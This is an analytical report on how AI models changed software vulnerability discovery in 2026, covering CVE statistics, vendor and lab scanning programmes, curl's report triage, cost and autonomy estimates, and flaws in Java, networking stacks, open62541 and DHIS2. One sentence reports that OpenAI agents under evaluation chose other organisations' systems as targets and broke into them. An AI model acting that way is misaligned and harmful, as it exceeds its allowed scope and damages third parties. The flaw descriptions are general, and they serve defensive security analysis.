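On 2 November the dashboard listed about 95 public CVE records from the programme. One flaw, in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge certificates and pass off a fake bank website as the real one. Another let outsiders run their own code on machines running the FreeBSD operating system without logging in. A third gave outsiders administrator rights in the messaging software Rocket.Chat, so some of the web flaws that nobody could judge in April can now be inspected. Other records cover OpenSSL, the Linux kernel, the telephone exchange software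 Asterisk, the industrial communication library open62541 and the health information system DHIS2.

Others matter much less to a power company. A dozen of the 95 are in the office suite LibreOffice, several of them in code that opens drawing files, and one is in a library that displays subtitles.

### Patch the Planet and Big Sleep

OpenAI started its own programme for open-source code on 22 June. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a partnership with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers use OpenAI's strongest security models and review the findings before maintainers receive them. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports hundreds of bugs after one week. By then the engineers had filed 51 issues and 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 19 projects, and many more findings were still being disclosed privately.

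By early November, the running totals in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* were 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and 472 patches accepted by maintainers. That is almost 29 issues per codebase, compared with seven or eight reports per project for Anthropic. The gap probably comes more from how the programmes work than from the models. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a full week on each codebase, and its count includes bugs and design concerns as well as vulnerabilities.

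Trail of Bits also quotes some of the maintainers anonymously. One writes that the project had a security audit the year before and had since received a stream of AI-assisted reports, yet the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. An audited project may therefore still have many undiscovered vulnerabilities, but we can't infer what a typical project gets because the firm picked the quotations.

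Google's Big Sleep, which found the SQLite flaw in 2024, has a far shorter list. Lbath and colleagues counted 87 reports on its public tracker by October 2026, of which the maintainers had fixed 82. This total isn't comparable with Anthropic's 37,966, because Google sends selected reports, while most of Anthropic's are suspected flaws that no person has looked at.

### Vendors scanning their own products

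Unlike outside researchers, software companies can fix the vulnerabilities they find. Their published figures therefore usually count repairs, which makes them more reliable than counts of candidate vulnerabilities. Microsoft's figures are the most striking.

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one day a month. Until last year there were around 100 at a time. In October 2026 there were 1,411, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) notes is more than in the whole of 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), gives the monthly counts:

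| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 159 | 112 |
| February | 63 | 59 |
| March | 57 | 83 |
| April | 126 | 165 |
| May | 78 | 137 |
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

The 2026 total is about 1.4 times the 2025 total for January to June, but more than eight times for July to November. This timing fits Microsoft's explanation. In July, the company warned customers to expect a large number of patches, partly because of MDASH, a harness in which agents built on several models scan Microsoft's code.

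Sources give different counts. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093 for November instead of 1,235. The difference of 142 equals the number of flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser that the higher count includes. Edge is built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, so one Chromium flaw can appear in both companies' totals. Krebs on Security puts Microsoft's total for the year at more than 5,100. IT之家 gives 5,155, although its monthly figures add up to 5,425.

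Google fixed 213 flaws in one Chrome release on 3 November. Oracle's November update, which covers its whole product range, fixed 652 flaws according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Java Flaw* (2026), or 655 according to other reports. In May, Anthropic said Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Neither release shows how many of its flaws AI models found.

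Mozilla's results suggest that one sweep is far from enough. Mythos Preview helped to find 271 flaws in Firefox in the spring. In November, The Vanguard USA reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 new ones. Firefox 160, released that month, fixed almost 100 flaws with CVE numbers, about half of them of high severity. Some of these may be in code that Mozilla wrote after the first sweep. Others may be older flaws that the first sweep missed, as one would expect from the test in which 38 of 265 flaws were each found by only one model.

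The Linux kernel has many owners and no equivalent of Microsoft's monthly total. According to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), its maintainers noticed in early 2026 that the AI-written reports they received had gone from mostly worthless to mostly useful. The clearest figures on the kernel are in the public CVE records, where it is one of six issuers that account for most of this year's growth in CVE records.

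Ordinary companies have also begun to scan their own code. Anthropic sells a product for this, Claude Security, and its customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks. There is no public list of these vulnerabilities or of the partners' 10,000.

### A flaw in Java

On 17 November 2026, Oracle fixed a flaw in Java that a small Californian security company, Calif, had found with GPT-6 Cyber. The flaw shows that a single mistake can affect many systems without necessarily being very dangerous.

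Java is a programming language and the software that runs programs written in it. About 90% of the 500 largest US companies use it. *AI helps find major security bug in Java*, a New York Times report by Volz and Freedman, lists banks, hospitals, airlines and government agencies among its users. The bug was in the part of Java that decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data, such as a picture or an encryption key, as ordinary text. Login systems and file uploads routinely use Base64.

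Java decodes faster on some processors by using special instructions that handle many bytes at once. The code for those instructions miscalculated a length, so it could write 64 bytes into a space that held as few as 50. An attacker might use the overrun to read secrets from the server's memory or to run code on it.

Quang Luong, a researcher at Calif, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to search some of the most complex parts of Java for vulnerabilities. According to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026), most of the early findings were useless, and the agent flagged the decoder only after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting. Finding the flaw took an hour in all, and the first working exploit took two more. Using the model cost less than $200 for this one success, not counting any searches that found nothing.

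The flaw Calif found was in Java itself, so a program could be vulnerable whatever components it used, unlike Log4Shell, which was in a component that programmers add to Java programs. Amazon, Microsoft, Red Hat, SAP and others distribute their own versions of Java, built from the same code, and each had to release a fix. Calif showed that an outsider could run code, without logging in, on servers with any of six well-known business products in their default settings, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Keycloak, which manages logins. The US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to look as well for copies of Java inside other vendors' applications and appliances, since inventories may not list them.

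However, Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) describes several limits on the danger. The faulty code runs only on fairly recent Intel and AMD processors, not on ARM, so a hospital's records server is much more likely to be exposed than a pump controller. No single exploit works everywhere, because an attacker has to find a way to reach the decoder in each application and then arrange the memory precisely. VulnCheck's researchers did not expect widespread attacks, but they found it trivial to crash an affected server. Repeated requests could keep it down, which may be all an attacker wants if the server supports a control room.

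The experts' severity scores reflect the same uncertainty. Oracle gave the flaw 8.1 out of 10, citing the difficulty of an attack, while Calif gave it 9.2 on a newer version of the scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* (2026) reports that some details leaked before the planned disclosure, as had happened weeks earlier with a flaw in the web language PHP. By 18 November nobody had reported an attack.

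### What the CVE records show

Laboratories and vendors choose which numbers to publish, and most of the underlying flaws stay private for months. Lbath and colleagues therefore used the public CVE list as it stood on 31 October 2026. For each of the 304,028 records published since 2018, they noted its issuer, the type of mistake, the severity score and any finder credited.

The number of vulnerability records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same period of 2026. Counts rose for every class of vulnerability and for about two thirds of the largest issuers. Six of the largest issuers accounted for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

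The flaws also look more serious. The share of scored records rated high or critical was 46% in 2025 and 56% from July to October 2026. Some of that increase may have come from issuers that usually deal with severe flaws publishing a larger share of the records, so Lbath and colleagues repeated the calculation with the mix of issuers held as it was in 2025. The share still rose, to 57%. But on that measure it had already climbed from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. It was therefore rising by about four points a year before the 2026 models existed, and the only change since then is that it has risen faster.

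The third change is that, between July and October 2026, the monthly number of severe flaws that had been in the code for a decade or more was 6 to 11 times what it had been in 2025. The range covers separate counts for the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. The team measured a flaw's age from the release that introduced it to the fix.

Most of this increase follows the general growth in records, since finders who report several times as many flaws of every age will also report several times as many old ones. The share of old flaws among the dated records also rose, by 6 to 9 percentage points, as one would expect if models are finding mistakes like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. The main weakness is that the researchers could date most of the kernel's records but only 2 to 3% of all others, so the result may not hold for hospital or substation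 software.

The recorded monthly count was still rising in October, though some practitioners expect the surge to end once models have worked through the existing code.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Between January and October 2026, 2,290 new records credited an AI system with finding the flaw, compared with 268 in 2025. This increase accounts for only about 4% of the 50,000 additional records. Such records made up 2.4 to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026.

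These figures are a minimum, since only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and researchers don't have to mention that they used a model. Microsoft's counts give an idea of how much is missing. From January to October it fixed roughly 3,000 more flaws than in the same period a year earlier, and it credits AI with much of the growth. That increase alone is larger than the total number of records, across all companies, that name an AI system.

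There is more indirect evidence of the same kind. The number of records that vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, after growing no more than 1.3-fold in any year since 2019. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, rose only 1.6-fold. Vendors already had access to their own code, so they must have changed what they did with it, most likely by using new tools. Newcomers, meaning people and teams that no earlier record had credited, also received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025.

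None of this yields a percentage, partly because the number of CVE records depends on reporting practices as well as on the number of flaws. A flaw gets a record only if someone decides to issue one. A vendor that used to fix minor flaws quietly can double its count by recording them, and a company that issues records for other people's software can raise the total by hiring staff. GitHub and VulnCheck, two of the six issuers behind most of the growth, issue many records for software they did not write. Flaws and records also don't always match one to one. Anthropic's dashboard shows a single finding in open62541 with two CVE records, while some maintainers on the same dashboard fixed a flaw without publishing any.

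Records that name an AI system were about as likely to be rated high or critical as other records from the same issuers, so severity ratings do not help isolate AI's contribution either. This could be because models find the same mix of flaws as people do, or because many of the other records also come from models, and the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool that is about 30 years old and runs in many products, including cars and medical devices. In 2025 he received 185 security reports, and fewer than 5% described a real security problem. By April 2026 the bad reports had almost stopped. About one in ten reports now described a vulnerability, and most of the others described a real bug. His team had fixed more vulnerabilities in three months than in either of the two previous years.

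Stenberg accepts that the models work but disputes how serious their findings are. In October he described the vulnerabilities in his project as mostly of low or medium severity, and proposed handling minor ones publicly. By November he had analysed 34 reports from Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities.

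This does not quite contradict Anthropic's claim of thousands of high and critical flaws, though the two are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's total comes from more than 1,000 projects, while Stenberg's experience is of one that experts have examined for decades. Some of the gap also comes from the model's severity ratings. Reviewers checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 1,094.

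## How often are the reports right, and what does a true finding cost?

Outside reviewers confirm more than nine in ten of the Anthropic findings they check, yet Stenberg rejects most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports in curl. To see how both can happen, suppose that the software at the invented pumping station contains 20 flaws, though nobody knows this, and that a scan of it produces 10 reports. Four measures describe how well the scan did:

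- The confirmation rate is the share of reviewed reports that describe real flaws. If reviewers confirm 8 of the 10, it is 80%.
- The share of existing flaws found, often called recall, is 8 out of 20, or 40%.
- Severity agreement is the share of real flaws that reviewers rate the same way as the model. If they do so for 6 of the 8, it is 75%.
- Reachability is the share of real flaws that an attacker could get at in practice. If 6 of the 8 are in a feature that the utility has switched off, it is 25%.

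A scan can have a high confirmation rate and still miss most of the flaws. If this scan had reported only the two flaws with the clearest crashes, its confirmation rate would have been 100%, but it would have found only 10% of the flaws.

### What Anthropic's 94% covers

By 2 November 2026, outside firms had examined 6,376 of Anthropic's candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic explains that this rate includes duplicates, which are real flaws that somebody had already reported. It also includes "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer will probably leave alone, for example because they are in code that outsiders can't normally reach. The rate is therefore generous, and it is little evidence that attackers could reach the flaws. Anthropic calls it only one proxy for impact and notes that the firms can make mistakes. The company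 considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to show progress.

The other 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates had not been through this review, and the share that are real flaws could be much lower. The firms don't get a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look high or critical. A candidate can also be a hypothesis that the model has never tested. At the same rate, the rest would include almost 30,000 more real flaws, but confirming that rate would require checking a representative sample of them.

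Severity is harder to judge than whether a bug exists. In April, Carlini and colleagues compared the model's severity ratings with those of hired experts on 198 reports. The ratings matched exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The team reasoned that if this held for the remaining findings, Anthropic had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

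The earlier agreement on severity did not hold in Anthropic's May review of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of the findings to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, which is about 69% of the real ones. This was also an easier test, since a flaw that reviewers lowered from critical to high still counted as a success. Selection may explain part of the drop, because a set containing only the model's highest ratings will include most of its exaggerations. But maintainers use those same ratings to decide which flaws to fix immediately.

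OpenAI said in March that overestimates of severity fell by more than 90% and false positives by more than 50% during the trial of its Codex Security product, according to it-daily. These percentages are hard to use without the starting levels, because a fall in false positives from 60% of reports to 29% would fit the claim, and so would a fall from 4% to 1.9%.

### How the reports to curl changed

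When Stenberg closed curl's bug bounty, he recalled that somewhat more than 15% of submissions had turned out to be vulnerabilities in the years before language models. In 2025 the share fell to about 5%. The incentives were bad because someone with a chatbot could produce a convincing report in minutes and might earn a reward, with no penalty if the report was false, while maintainers spent a good deal of time on false reports. curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026.

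By early April 2026, Stenberg said, the problem had become a "plain security report tsunami", in remarks the software developer Willison (2026) collected on his blog. Later that month, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the confirmation rate was back to 15 to 16%, although some other accounts from that spring put it closer to one in ten. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use.

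The end of the bounty can't fully explain the change, because people from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Wireshark, told Stenberg they had seen it too. Better models probably explain much of it. Stenberg notes that reports now often come with a working demonstration of the problem. Producing one used to be a difficult part of a researcher's job and now takes "a prompt or two".

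By October he was telling critics of AI that he could not ignore such reports because they were typically accurate. He still complained that the reports were far too long and that models were still bad at distinguishing bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging severity, though he added that people are bad at this too.

A batch that arrived on 5 November shows how much depends on this distinction. curl had enrolled in OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects at their request, and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict on the whole batch:

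| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one had the problem backwards. Its suggested repair would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described something real, close to the 94.2% figure from Anthropic's outside firms, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. Most of the apparent conflict between Anthropic and Stenberg comes from whether they count all real findings or only vulnerabilities. The 11% is also a little low, because curl had recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability to cope with the volume of reports.

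Many of the reports are rejected because the bug can't be reached in real use. Stenberg describes models that try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, in a sequence that no real application would use. He thinks giving such a bug a CVE record doesn't help users and creates a lot of work for everyone who has to respond to it.

Although most of its reports are trivial, the same scanner also found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which Anthropic reported in September. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. The team rated it high rather than critical because a successful attack needs several unlikely conditions, including a particular memory layout that varies between systems, and an attempt would most likely just cause a crash.

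### What human review adds

heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* describes a Mythos Preview scan of curl in May that reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. After a few hours' work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were behaviour already explained in the documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and its report included a warning that curl was among the most heavily tested C programs in existence.

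In June, a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl and delivered 22 issues, one of which the curl team treated as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email. The other 21 may still be real bugs, and the firm counts bugs as well as vulnerabilities. Its automated pipeline runs two checks for false positives on each suspected flaw, and further checks for duplicates. OpenAI says that only the strongest evidence then goes to engineers for manual confirmation.

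The security company Aisle did much better. Over about a year, its engineers used AI tools to find 35 curl flaws that received CVE records, more than any other person or group has found. Stenberg credits both the tools and the skilled people behind them. We don't know how many suspected flaws Aisle's engineers discarded before reporting, but those took up none of the curl maintainers' time.

Lbath and colleagues contrast curl's 5% in 2025 with a 97% confirmation rate at wolfSSL, the cryptography company that enables Stenberg to work on curl full-time. They take the 97% from an October 2026 company post about an Anthropic programme. The two figures come from very different conditions. Curl's covers whatever strangers sent to a project that paid rewards, mostly before good models were available. WolfSSL's dates from a year when models were far stronger, and the programme apparently had its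 own checks and did not reward volume.

wolfSSL also says that it had been running AI scanners on its own code for a long time, and therefore received far fewer reports than other projects. The company adds internal reviews and outside audits to this. These habits explain a small number of reports better than a high confirmation rate, because they leave fewer real flaws for outsiders to find. The nature of the software may matter too. Several of the wolfSSL flaws in Anthropic's records let someone forge a signature or certificate, and a cryptography company can hardly call that an ordinary bug.

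### The flaws that nobody reports

A high confirmation rate doesn't measure how many flaws a scan missed. Nobody can calculate the share of flaws a scan found in real software, because nobody knows the total.

Tests on known flaws give a partial answer. On the 344 browser and kernel flaws collected by Lee and colleagues, the best combination of agent and model, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, reproduced 58%, while GLM-5, an open-weight model, reproduced 13 flaws, or 4%. Codex and Claude Code solved rather different sets of the browser flaws, so running both would have found more than running either alone. Newer models would presumably score higher. But the agents worked on prepared copies of software that contained a known flaw, and someone scanning a utility's software doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find.

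Another way is to pool the results of many scans. The best combination of model and harness in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study found 60% of the pooled flaws. Its share of all flaws is at most 60%, because the pool leaves out flaws that every combination missed.

The overlap between two scans also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose one scan of the pumping station's software finds 8 flaws and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The larger scan has found half of the flaws that the smaller one found. If the scans are independent, it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. But two models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Close agreement between a utility's two scans is therefore only weak evidence that they found most of the flaws.

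### How much can the agents do alone?

A high confirmation rate may come from a system that worked alone or from one that experts guided at each step. To distinguish these cases, Lbath and colleagues use one scale for correctness and another for autonomy, which is modelled on the levels of driving automation.

The autonomy scale runs from A0 to A5. A system at A0 contributes nothing. At A1 it advises a person who does the work, and at A2 it carries out steps a person specifies. At A3 it plans and runs the whole task, but someone still has to set up each target or help it when it gets stuck. At A4 it completes the task on a given target without help, and at A5 it chooses its own targets and works on them over long periods.

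Correctness is the share of delivered results that hold up. C0 means most do not, and C1 means most do. C2 means the results are as reliable as an expert's, or about 90% correct where nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 requires the same reliability on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. The researchers also grade the evidence. E1 is a developer's own report, E2 is a report with details that others can check, and E3 is a result that an independent party has confirmed.

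The table gives the highest results on real software by 7 November 2026.

| Task | Systems for selected partners | Systems open to anyone | Open-weight models | Evidence for the highest results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 | Mostly independent confirmation |
| Confirming flaws | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 | Mostly independent confirmation |
| Writing patches | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A2, C2 | Checkable details |
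| Checking patches | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A3, C1 | Mostly developers' own reports |

The C3 rating is based on Mythos Preview's findings, 90.6% of which reviewers confirmed in May. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a commercial agent that anyone can use. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, 94.5% of the reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, were correct. Some agents inside the laboratories have reached A5 at finding and confirming flaws, with C1 correctness, but they did so through unwanted behaviour. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation chose other organisations' systems as targets and broke into them.

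There is less evidence on repair. The top rating for patching comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for partners, which had to roll back only 0.53% of its fixes. I treat this as weak evidence of correctness, because engineers roll back a patch when it breaks something, and a patch that fixes only half of a flaw can break nothing and go unnoticed. For checking patches, the rating of publicly available systems falls from A4 to A3 if we exclude results that rest only on developers' own reports. On one benchmark, a language model's verdicts on patches agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases.

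The correctness grades also depend on who judges the reports. If we went by curl's verdict on the 45 reports in November, the 11% would put the scanner at C0, while the 91% that described something real would put it at C2. The study accepts confirmation from a maintainer, a vendor or an independent reviewer, and they don't always agree.

AI agents did most of the scoring for the study. When two of the researchers first scored 16 entries themselves, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only 10. After they wrote stricter rules and had the agents rescore everything, they agreed on 15 of 16. The scale is still the best comparison available, but a one-level difference between two systems may not mean much.

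### The price of a search

Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen others. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50.

The cost of finding such a flaw includes the failed runs as well as the successful $50 one, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. If each run costs $20 and has one chance in a thousand of finding a particular flaw, the expected cost of finding it is $20 divided by 0.001, or $20,000. Even a thousand runs would have only about a 63% chance of finding it. The true chance per run could well be several times higher or lower, since this estimate rests on a single success.

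Dividing the whole bill by all the findings is fairer. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost up to $500. The same team spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg. These found the 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones, at roughly $1,000 to $2,000 each. Both figures leave out the cost of searching projects where the search found nothing worth reporting, as do the $116 for Heelan's Linux flaw and the $200 for Calif's Java flaw.

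Prices also vary widely between models. Infosecurity Magazine reported in April that Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens (fragments of words), five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Cheaper models can be good enough for some jobs. Lbath and colleagues cite the security firm RunSybil, which reported in June that it had reproduced top results from DARPA's contest for $600 using publicly available models. Each finalist had a budget of $135,000, though the contest's flaws were no longer new by June.

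### The price of checking

Human review can easily cost more than the search. Assuming an engineer costs $150 an hour, the week Trail of Bits spent on curl cost $6,000, or about $270 for each of the 22 issues. Only one of them was a confirmed vulnerability, so that vulnerability cost $6,000, excluding the cost of the model.

The general rule is to add the cost of the search to the cost of reviewing every report, then divide by the number of reports that prove real. Suppose that a scan of the pumping station's software costs $20,000 and yields 100 reports, and that a reviewer needs two hours for each, at the same $150 an hour. The total is $50,000. The cost per real flaw then depends on the confirmation rate:

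| Confirmation rate | Real flaws | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 94 | $532 |
| 11% | 11 | $4,545 |
| 5% | 5 | $10,000 |

Cheaper models would have a limited effect on this cost because most of it is human labour. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a validated finding will eventually fall 4.7-fold a year, a rate they take from work by the research group Epoch AI on the price of model performance. If only the price of the search fell that much, the cost per real flaw at a 94% confirmation rate would drop from $532 to about $364, nearly nine tenths of it for human labour. At the same two hours per report, reviewing Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates would take one person about 35 years of full-time work and cost about $9.5 million.

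Several thousand dollars is still cheap for finding a serious flaw in a browser. Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one that Lee and colleagues came across while building their test, and more than $1.5 million in total for some of the 103 flaws they collected from Chrome's JavaScript engine. But several thousand dollars is a lot to spend on finding a low-severity bug in curl, which pays no bounty.

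When reports come from outside, the finder does the searching, but the maintainer does much of the review. If each report took two hours to review, curl's maintainers would have spent about 40 hours per real vulnerability in 2025, and about 13 hours at the confirmation rate Stenberg gave in April 2026. But they were also getting twice as many reports by then, so their total review time would have doubled.

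## What has been found in industrial, medical and telephone equipment?

Most findings so far are in browsers, operating systems and other software that anyone can download. Much less is public about the code inside pumps, bedside monitors and controllers. Some of the best evidence comes from the security company Forescout, which published *Finding Critical Infrastructure Bugs with Off-the-Shelf AI* on 12 November 2026.

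### Ten networking stacks

Every device on a network needs a TCP/IP stack, the code that splits data into packets for sending and puts incoming packets back together. The stack has to process packets before any program can require a password from the sender. Makers of small devices usually buy a stack or take a free one such as lwIP. In an earlier project, Forescout traced the stacks it had studied to infusion pumps, patient information systems, industrial controllers and equipment that electrical utilities use.

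The new study covered ten stacks, some of them available only as compiled code. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* describes the harness, which combines generally available Claude models with existing security tools. It works in three stages:

- Code scanners flag suspicious patterns, such as copying more data than the reserved memory can hold. The researchers drew on records of their earlier investigations to write the 32 scanning rules.
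- Agents examine whether an attacker could reach the flagged code and exploit it.
- The harness tries to run the software and produce an input that triggers the flaw. Researchers can step in to guide it.

Here, 32 rules determine where an agent looks, so it will probably never see a flaw that matches none of them. In Anthropic's harness, the model decides where to look.

| Stage | Findings | Share of initial findings |
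|---|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 | 100% |
| Left after removing duplicates | 312 | 86% |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 99 | 27% |
| Previously unknown | 66 | 18% |

Forescout confirmed 32% of the 312 distinct candidates, compared with the 94% that outside firms confirm for Anthropic. But the two rates come from different points in the process, because Forescout's candidates had not yet gone through the stage that runs the software, which should remove most false alarms. The researchers rated about 34 of the 66 new flaws (52%) as high or critical.

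The team also checked the harness against 82 known flaws, and it found 33 (40%). That figure is probably too high, since the rules came partly from the team's own experience with such flaws. If the harness found the same share of the unknown flaws, the ten stacks contained about 164 of them, and it missed nearly 100. This estimate is rough because the unknown flaws may be harder or easier to find than the known ones.

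The harness did best on memory errors in code that processes network traffic. It did worse on mistakes in logic or design, which don't cause crashes, such as using a predictable value where a random one is needed.

Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes an earlier Forescout test in which agents found four new flaws in OpenNDS, the software behind the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's team had missed one of them when it analysed the code by hand.

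### Ninety hours against nine months

The automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation about 80. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports that the researchers estimate the same work would have taken nine months without AI. They base this on the manual code analysis in Project Memoria, an investigation they carried out in 2020 and 2021.

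The 90 hours exclude the time spent building the harness. The team had to write and refine the rules, prepare environments to run the software, and improve the agents' instructions. It also had a head start, because Project Memoria had already covered seven of the ten stacks. The manual project also had a wider scope. Forescout's *Project Memoria* reports 97 vulnerabilities in 14 stacks over 18 months, including nine months of code analysis.

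For one person working 40 hours a week, nine months is about 1,560 hours, or 17 times as long as 90 hours. Counting every hour in those nine months would inflate the ratio to 73. A 17-fold difference is still a large saving, and a company that reuses the harness on more stacks can spread the work of building it across them.

Infosecurity Magazine gives the cost of automated code inspection as $935, or $2.58 for each of the 362 initial findings, most of which were duplicates or false alarms. Including the tests that ran the software, the models cost roughly $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or $18 to $35 per new flaw. The 80 hours of validation add $12,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier for an engineer, bringing the cost to a little over $200 per new flaw.

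That is still cheap, partly because validation averaged only 15 minutes per candidate. Inspecting compiled code cost about six times as much as inspecting source code and took twice as long. This difference matters a lot for equipment whose makers keep their source code secret.

### The affected products

Siemens has identified affected controllers in its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON lines, which run heating, ventilation and similar equipment in large buildings. Other manufacturers are still investigating. CERT@VDE's *Bulletins*, a German collection of warnings about industrial products, describes an earlier flaw that affected the same three lines. It was in the Nucleus stack's code for obtaining a network address, and Siemens released several updates for it. But owners can't count on an update. CISA's *ICSA-25-254-05* lists no available fix for an unrelated 2025 flaw in APOGEE PXC and TALON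 TC controllers.

None of this shows that any particular hospital or office block is in danger, since that depends on how each building connects its equipment.

Forescout believed 54 of the 66 new flaws were still present in the latest versions, so it reported them to the developers. The other 12 presumably affect only older versions, but devices can keep running old versions for years. Several projects have released fixes. Forescout is withholding the names of three stacks while their maintainers investigate.

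The researchers took firmware from a discontinued wireless access point whose manufacturer no longer exists. The harness examined its stack and also found seven flaws specific to the device, including administrator credentials that the owner cannot change and a memory error in the function for uploading new firmware. Because nobody can write a fix, an owner can only isolate such a device or replace it.

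### Programs for factories, clinics and telephones

Anthropic's public records include flaws in several programs that matter to essential services. The table shows their severity ratings on the company's dashboard as of 2 November. Two records can describe the same finding.

| Program | Public CVE records | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open62541 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
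| DHIS2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asterisk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FreeRDP | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| wolfSSL | 13 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Only four of the roughly 95 records concern open62541, DHIS2 and Asterisk, the three programs here used specifically in industry, healthcare or telephony. More may follow as disclosure windows close.

**open62541** is a free implementation of OPC UA, a standard that lets machines from different manufacturers exchange readings and commands. Equipment makers and software companies can build it into their own products. A message may contain a grid of values and its dimensions, which the program multiplies to check that they match the number of values. If the result is too large for the space reserved for it, it wraps round, as the packet numbers did in OpenBSD. With 8-bit numbers, for example, the result for a 16 by 17 grid would wrap round from 272 to 16. A message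 with only 16 values could then pass the check, and the program would go on to use memory far outside them.

This one mistake has two CVE records because it can have two effects. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63559* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers reading memory that should stay private and gives scores of 7.5 and 8.7 on two versions of the severity scale. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65423* (2026) covers writing to memory, which requires the attacker to already have some access rights, and gives a score of 8.8. It had no known exploitation at the end of July.

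According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PJV7Z0AR · open62541*, the model found the flaw by reading the code, and nobody had triggered it by running the program when the company sealed its report. This is weaker evidence than the crashes that support most findings of memory flaws, but the reviewing firm and the maintainer both agreed with the model's high severity rating.

The records became public on 30 July. Ganesh (2026) tracked the flaw for Fedora, a version of Linux, in *CVE-2026-63559 open62541*, and Fedora had corrected packages by 17 September.

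Another open62541 flaw, which isn't on Anthropic's list, became public on the same day. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63362* (2026) describes a malformed packet that could stop the program from working and says the maintainer has prepared fixes.

Health ministries in dozens of countries use **DHIS2** to collect and analyse health data from clinics. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-FW0V6SAJ · dhis2/dhis2-core*, the program built a database command partly from the text of a user's request. It handled the search value safely but inserted the column name directly into the command. A user could therefore add their own database commands and read anything in the database, including any patient data it held.

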